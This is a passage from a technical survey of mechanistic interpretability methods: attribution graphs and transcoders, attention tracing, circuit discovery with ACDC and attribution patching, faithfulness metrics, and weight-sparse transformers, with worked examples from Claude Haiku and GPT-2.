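3. **Add error nodes.** An error node supplies the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. With these corrections, the replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original on this prompt. Even a bad transcoder would pass this check, because the error nodes make up for whatever it gets wrong.

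4. **Compute the edges.** The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry information from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at the target's layer. It leaves out the MLPs because the features replace them.

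5. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential part of the graph.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, so that the edge is 2.4. If other features add 0.9 and error nodes subtract 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 3.0. With a threshold of 1, it is active at 3.0, and 80% of that comes from "Dallas". (These numbers are invented.)

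Pruning also has to account for indirect effects. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $\bar A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Because the algorithm ignores signs, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer is as likely to survive as one that promotes it.

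People then have to label the features and group related ones into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. Grouping is necessary because single features are often too specific. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. But grouping involves human judgement, and labels can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as being for any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

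### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" features.

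To find out whether Haiku really works this way, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' contributions inside the original model:

| Intervention | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" |
| Inhibit the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Inhibit the "Texas" features and activate "California" features | "Sacramento" |

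The researchers found the "California" features by building a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Inhibiting "Dallas" also weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, as the graph predicts. When they swapped in features for something other than a US state, they needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

The swap is good evidence that features for the state can determine which capital Haiku names, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the shortcut. The "California" features might also carry some information about Sacramento, which would let them promote the new answer without any lookup. A test like the earlier one with France and China, in which the same swap has to work for several questions, would help rule this out.

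The interventions are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Features are never negative in a normal run, but the researchers usually clamp them to a negative multiple of their normal value because setting them to zero often changes the answer too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism, but another possible reason is that the model relies on a feature less than the graph suggests.

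The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLPs there would output with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values while the rest of the model runs. Within that range, direct effects on other features have to agree with the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. So if inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas", this may confirm very little. The effects on later features and on the answer are a real test, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the effect on the answer. They also fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, which limits how far they could adjust their explanation to fit the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

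### A simple fact and a simple sum

Ameisen and colleagues studied factual recall by tracing the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path, so part of the model's confidence in the answer does not depend on Jordan.

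The graph also has direct edges from the "Michael Jordan" features to "basketball" that pass only through attention heads. These edges don't quite fit either algorithm from the France example, "look up, then move" or "move, then look up". The name's features may already encode the sport, or the attention heads' matrices may convert information about the player into information about the sport while moving it.

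Lindsey and colleagues noticed a pattern in Haiku's graphs that seems to support "move, then look up". At earlier tokens, the pruned graphs often have features only in early layers, while the final token has features at every depth. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the model fetches information early and does much of its computation at the final token. But the cross-layer design could produce some of this pattern. An early feature at "Dallas" can stand in for the output of later MLPs at the same token, so the model may be active in those later layers even when the graph has no features there.

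The results on arithmetic were more surprising. In Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path finds the last digit, with features for 6 and 9 activating features for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, for example as about 92. Together, the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

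This account has no carry step. In the addition experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a flexible map produced a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B that the model didn't seem to need. Haiku is a different model, so its graph can't explain that result, but the graph does show why it is risky to start by assuming that a model adds by the textbook method.

A graph for one sum doesn't show that the model handles other sums the same way. Ameisen and colleagues checked whether it does by examining the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Over all features, these weights are hard to interpret because many pairs with strong connections are never active together. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense and matched the graph for 36+59.

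### How well the graphs predict the model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically on the 18-layer model.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of unexplained error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for partly explained paths. On a single prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", the graph built with cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the one built with per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

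A graph can do well on both scores and still be wrong about the model, because the scores measure only the replacement model. To test the edges, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking which features matter most to which others. Some of this agreement probably comes from the experiment's design, since it used the same kind of intervention that fixes direct effects within a range of layers.

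The hardest test compared how activations shifted when the same small change was made to the original model and to the corrected replacement model for that prompt. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An appendix gives a range of 0.6–0.8 for the largest transcoder. The similarity fell with each further layer, and the sizes of the shifts diverged even more. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. Long chains in a graph therefore deserve less trust than the short links that form them, because a claim such as "Dallas activates Texas, which activates Austin" depends on several steps in a row.

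Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This is a rough personal estimate, and they stress that the examples they published are successes. They also say that failing to find a problem in a model with this method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### When the graph leaves out the important step

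Many of the failures come from freezing attention. A graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one token and not another.

Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features at the earlier token raising the logit of "Sally" at the end. This is true but not very helpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. Earlier research had already given an answer for small models, in which certain attention heads attend to the token that followed the current word earlier in the text. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graph is a step backwards in this respect.

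The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question. Researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because the letter B appears next to the second option. The graph does not show how the model decided that 1945 was the right year.

Error nodes can hide just as much. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

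Graphs also show only active features, but sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature was switched off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default when a user asks one. Features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. A researcher needs to know about the suppressed features to explain why the model answers instead of declining, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

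A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can trace its inputs even when it is off. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, does this by breaking down the feature's total input before the threshold is applied. That total is informative even when it is negative and the feature's activation is zero. But the researcher still has to pick the right feature from millions of inactive ones.

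### Tracing why a head attends

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial solution to the attention problem. A head's attention score for two tokens is, before scaling and the softmax, a product of the residual stream at the attending position, $h_q$, and the one at the attended position, $h_k$. If each is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

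$$h_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for bias and error}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the terms by size shows which features at the two tokens made the head attend. The researchers also calculate how much of each edge passed through each head to find which heads to examine.

For the text about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as such a name by attending from first names to the titles before them. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first group's input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts. The intervention covered 3–10% of the model's heads. They think they needed so many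 because other heads compensate when a few stop attending. When they prevented this by freezing the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the option with 1945. Moving this feature to other options supported that explanation. But when the researchers tried to trace how the model knew that 1945 was correct, error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question. So they explained how the model picks the letter once it has recognised the right answer, but not how it recalls the fact.

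Researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, expecting it to retrieve the colour and compare it with "yellow". They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to work similarly on "18+5=23". This suggests that a model can check a fact without first recalling it, so a circuit for one task may not explain the other.

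The new method has its own limitations. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may describe the model only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also explains attention scores one pair of tokens at a time, although the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

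*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining what individual attention heads do across many texts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts and applies this method to large language models.

### Open tools and a study of planning

Anthropic's transcoders for Claude are not public, but researchers can build graphs for open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025. It computes and prunes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test a hypothesis. Trained transcoders are available for Gemma 2 (2B parameters), Gemma 3 (270M to 27B), Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen-3 (up to 14B) and GPT-OSS (20B), though many of these models have only per-layer versions. The tutorial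 runs on a free cloud GPU.

Users can run the same library on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything. They can browse existing graphs, create new ones and look up the texts that activate a feature. For Gemma 2 (2B), they can also intervene on features. Grouping the features is still slow, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method whose groups Neuronpedia can display. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuits.

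In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library that researchers can use to train transcoders for other models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Both are higher than in the "telephone" example, but the models and prompts differ, so this doesn't show that the transcoders are better. The library still freezes attention. Larger models also need far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 for one with 5 million on the 9-billion-parameter version.

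These tools let researchers check on open models a claim by Lindsey and colleagues that Haiku can plan its rhymes in advance. They traced a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". Changing these features at other tokens didn't affect the final word. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

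In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to study planning in open models, including Qwen-3. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it predicts a word before the model writes it and causally affects that word. A feature that appears early meets only the first condition, and testing the second requires an intervention. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing one took from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that planning emerges as models get larger. But each model size has its own transcoders, so if a small model's graph has no planning features, the model may not plan or its transcoders may not have captured them, as with Haiku's poems.

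## Extracting a circuit from a trained model

An attribution graph covers one output token on one prompt. Researchers often want to explain a behaviour across many prompts, such as how a model names the country for any given capital. To do this, they look for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. They need a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, a score such as a logit difference, and a replacement value for each activation they ablate.

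A circuit that passes the test is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested, under the type of ablation used. This is a claim that the circuit's components together mediate the behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit. The paper introduced the task with John and Mary, in which the model has to supply the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small does this correctly 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

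The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching. They found three attention heads in late layers that directly raise the logit of the right name by copying whichever name they attend to. Four earlier heads shift the attention of these "name movers" away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. The heads seem to follow a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. They mainly pass along the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.

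The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. One class lowers the score of the right name. Another consists of eight backup heads, which take over the copying when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. The circuit doesn't include the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout, but the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

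### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that mention three unrelated names. These averages keep information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. The circuit is faithful if its average logit difference, $F(C)$, is close to that of the whole model, $F(M)$. The difference $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

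Faithfulness isn't enough, because a model may have two circuits that each do the whole job. Either one alone would be faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only one would be wrong about what happens when it fails. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

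$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that $K$ has been removed. With two parallel circuits, removing the one that the researchers found leaves $C$ with nothing, while $M$ carries on with the other.

There are too many sets of heads to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and its discoverers could not explain how, because most of these sets mixed heads from several classes.

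Minimality requires every component to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set $K$ such that removing both the head and $K$ gave a noticeably different score from removing $K$ alone. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets of heads showed that it was much less complete than the full circuit.

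Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on new inputs. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". This supports the account, but a model that discarded every repeated name would have had no name left to choose. GPT-2 small still got most of these sentences right, so it must also be using something else.

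### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, each later component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, and an edge is one term in that sum. The algorithm starts with the whole graph, $G$, and prunes it to a subgraph, $H$:

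1. Go to the component nearest the output and pick one of its incoming edges.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, leaving all other edges as they are.
3. Run the model on the set of prompts and measure how far its output distribution has moved from the original.
4. Drop the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

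where $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph without the edge and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. Otherwise, restore it.

5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then for the next component back, until none are left.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the edges already removed have produced a divergence of 0.020. The next edge is removed if dropping it raises the divergence to 0.024, an increase of 0.004, but kept if the divergence would rise to 0.045, an increase of 0.025.

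One test case was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It did less well on other tests. The results depended heavily on the score and on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

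Backup components pose a related problem. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, the loop drops whichever it tests first, because the behaviour continues without it. It then keeps the second, which has become necessary. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and it doesn't show that the missing edge mattered.

The loop runs the model at least once for each edge, or about 32,000 times for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Because the algorithm tests each edge only once, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the compute required as growing exponentially. A large model would need too many runs, and each run would be slower.

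### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids most of these runs by estimating what patching would do. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to an activation, and the method assumes that the effect of the full change is proportional. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

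$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The loss can be the negative of any score, such as a logit difference. Running the model on both prompts gives every $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so three passes are enough to score all the edges. The researcher then keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

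Syed and colleagues compared this edge version with ACDC on three tasks with known circuits, and it matched those circuits better on two of the tasks. Yet on the small model used for the third task, the estimates agreed poorly with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice the true effects. A rough ranking can evidently be enough to recover known circuits, which are themselves imperfect. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

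The method fails completely where the gradient is zero. Suppose a score equals $a$ up to a maximum of 1, and corrupting the prompt lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The score falls from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is zero because the score is already at its maximum at $a = 3$, where the gradient is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients:

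$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Big)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the researchers use $m = 5$. In the example above, five evenly spaced values of $a$ are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change in the score is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true change is −1, so the estimate is still off by 0.4, but it is much closer than an estimate of zero.

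Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they produced in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. On factual recall, one of their six tasks, with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", integrated gradients gave circuits that scored at least 0.2 higher than the plain method's at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. But on the task with John and Mary, both methods levelled off at around 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

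They also tested whether circuits for different tasks are interchangeable. The circuits for naming a capital's country and a country's capital each worked well on the other's task. In another task, the model had to name the category of a thing, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". The circuit for this task shared many components with the one for capitals, with an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. One reason may be that the category circuit is much larger. Two circuits can therefore share many parts without either replacing the other, so overlap is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly.

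### When attribution patching is wrong

Averaging gradients helps, but it doesn't show in advance which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error itself. Let $M(a)$ be the model's score as a function of one activation, and let patching change $a$ by $\delta$. The first-order estimate is $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$, and its error is

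$$\big[M(a + \delta) - M(a)\big] - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. It measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves.

Earlier fixes measured this curvature at the patched component, for example in a neuron's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from the layers that respond to the change. Across three families of models, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, larger than the errors without any correction.

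They add the missing term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, to the estimate. Building $H$ in full would take a great deal of computation, but differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ with only one extra backward pass. Suppose the score is $a^2$ and patching lowers $a$ from 3 to 1, so the true change is −8. The first-order estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$, and adding the correction of +4 gives −8. When the function is not quadratic, the correction can overshoot for large $\delta$, so a second version divides the change into several steps and corrects each one.

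The correction term also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by that of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, this is 4/12, or 0.33. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Researchers can then correct the estimates for the flagged components only.

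The gains vary a lot. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
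| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

For factual recall, the estimates start out worst and improve least. This may be partly because the factual prompts were corrupted with a random token, which may disrupt the model more than the name swaps used in other tasks. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the task with years also used random tokens, and its error on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. Whatever the cause, anyone looking for a factual-recall circuit should check the leading candidates with exact patching.

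Integrated gradients did about as well as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on models of 8 billion parameters or more, where they estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their count, ten steps of integrated gradients need as many backward passes as the five-step correction, which they did run on models of that size. The correction may therefore save less compute than it appears to.

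Better estimates don't always change the circuit much. In GPT-2, plain attribution patching already found 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest for the John and Mary task, and the correction found all 20. The correction moved one head that helps detect repeated names from 27th place to 12th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. These estimates are still judged against exact patching of one component at a time, so even a perfect estimate would have the same trouble with backup heads.

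### How much the score depends on the test

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as a single number, such as the 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested that circuit again and found that the number depends heavily on how researchers run the test. They also compared seven earlier studies of various behaviours and found that no two had used the same method.

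Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although they described their circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit on its own gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This version of the test most closely matches the original hypothesis, so the result casts some doubt on it. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

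A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 8 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.5, or 78%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. These numbers are invented, but Miller and colleagues also found higher scores when the percentages were calculated first. Scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% even if its logit difference is far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

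Some of these differences arise because different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences preserves that signal, so a circuit tested this way only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a single best circuit until the researcher has also chosen an ablation. In tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known in advance, they also found that one connection belonged in the circuit under one ablation but not under another.

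The search methods are unstable too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) found that the results of attribution patching with integrated gradients change with the prompts and the method's settings. If a researcher reports one circuit from one run, readers can't judge how much of it would reappear in another.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark lets researchers compare methods on the same terms. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) describes its two tracks, which span four tasks and five models. In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This avoids an arbitrary choice of circuit size but still requires a choice of ablation. Attribution patching and methods that learn which components to mask did best. In the other track, which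 tests methods for finding variables inside activations, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark. The most effective ideas for circuits were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions, which fits the evidence on variance. In the track for variables, entrants made large gains with non-linear maps. Those gains need more caution because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

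### Training a model to have small circuits

The methods above take the model as it is, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers to make their circuits easier to find (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released by OpenAI in November 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually increased the share of zeros, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

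The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then trained a mask that removes as many units as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The units are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, all much smaller than a whole head. An edge is one nonzero weight. The mask fixes each removed unit at its average over all the training data. This is a stricter test than using the average over similar sentences, because it also removes information shared by every prompt in the task.

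In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP becomes active for either kind of quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
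3. The head uses the other neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the last token, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main parts and the rest of the network, so these parts may have other roles in other kinds of text. The researchers found that only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training data.

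A second circuit shows how evidence beyond ablation can support a claim about a mechanism. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far. If it really takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers tried longer lists on the full model, it began to close nested lists with too few brackets, a mistake they hadn't known about until they used the circuit to predict it.

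On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and picked them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time.

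Sparsity makes a model less capable if the total number of parameters stays the same. Larger sparse models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, lead author leogao (2025) says the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models directly. He hopes instead for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

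A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show how an ordinary, dense model does the same task. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate activations between them at every layer. They trained the pair so that a run could switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the dense model's output. They call these results preliminary. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a replacement, so a researcher has to intervene on the dense model to check that both compute the answer the same way.

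## Compiling programs into transformers and recovering programs from them

Nobody knows the true circuit for the John and Mary task, so when a search method disagrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, either could be wrong. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested the components of GPT-2 small one at a time by replacing each component's output with its output on another sentence. Replacing some heads outside the circuit changed the answer more often than replacing some heads inside it. Replacing the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues didn't study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

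One way to test an interpretability method is to try it on a transformer built from a known program. A researcher writes the program, a compiler converts it into the transformer's weights, and the researcher then uses the method to look for the program's parts in the network. Because the researcher knows what each component does, they can check whether the method's result is correct.

### From a program to weights

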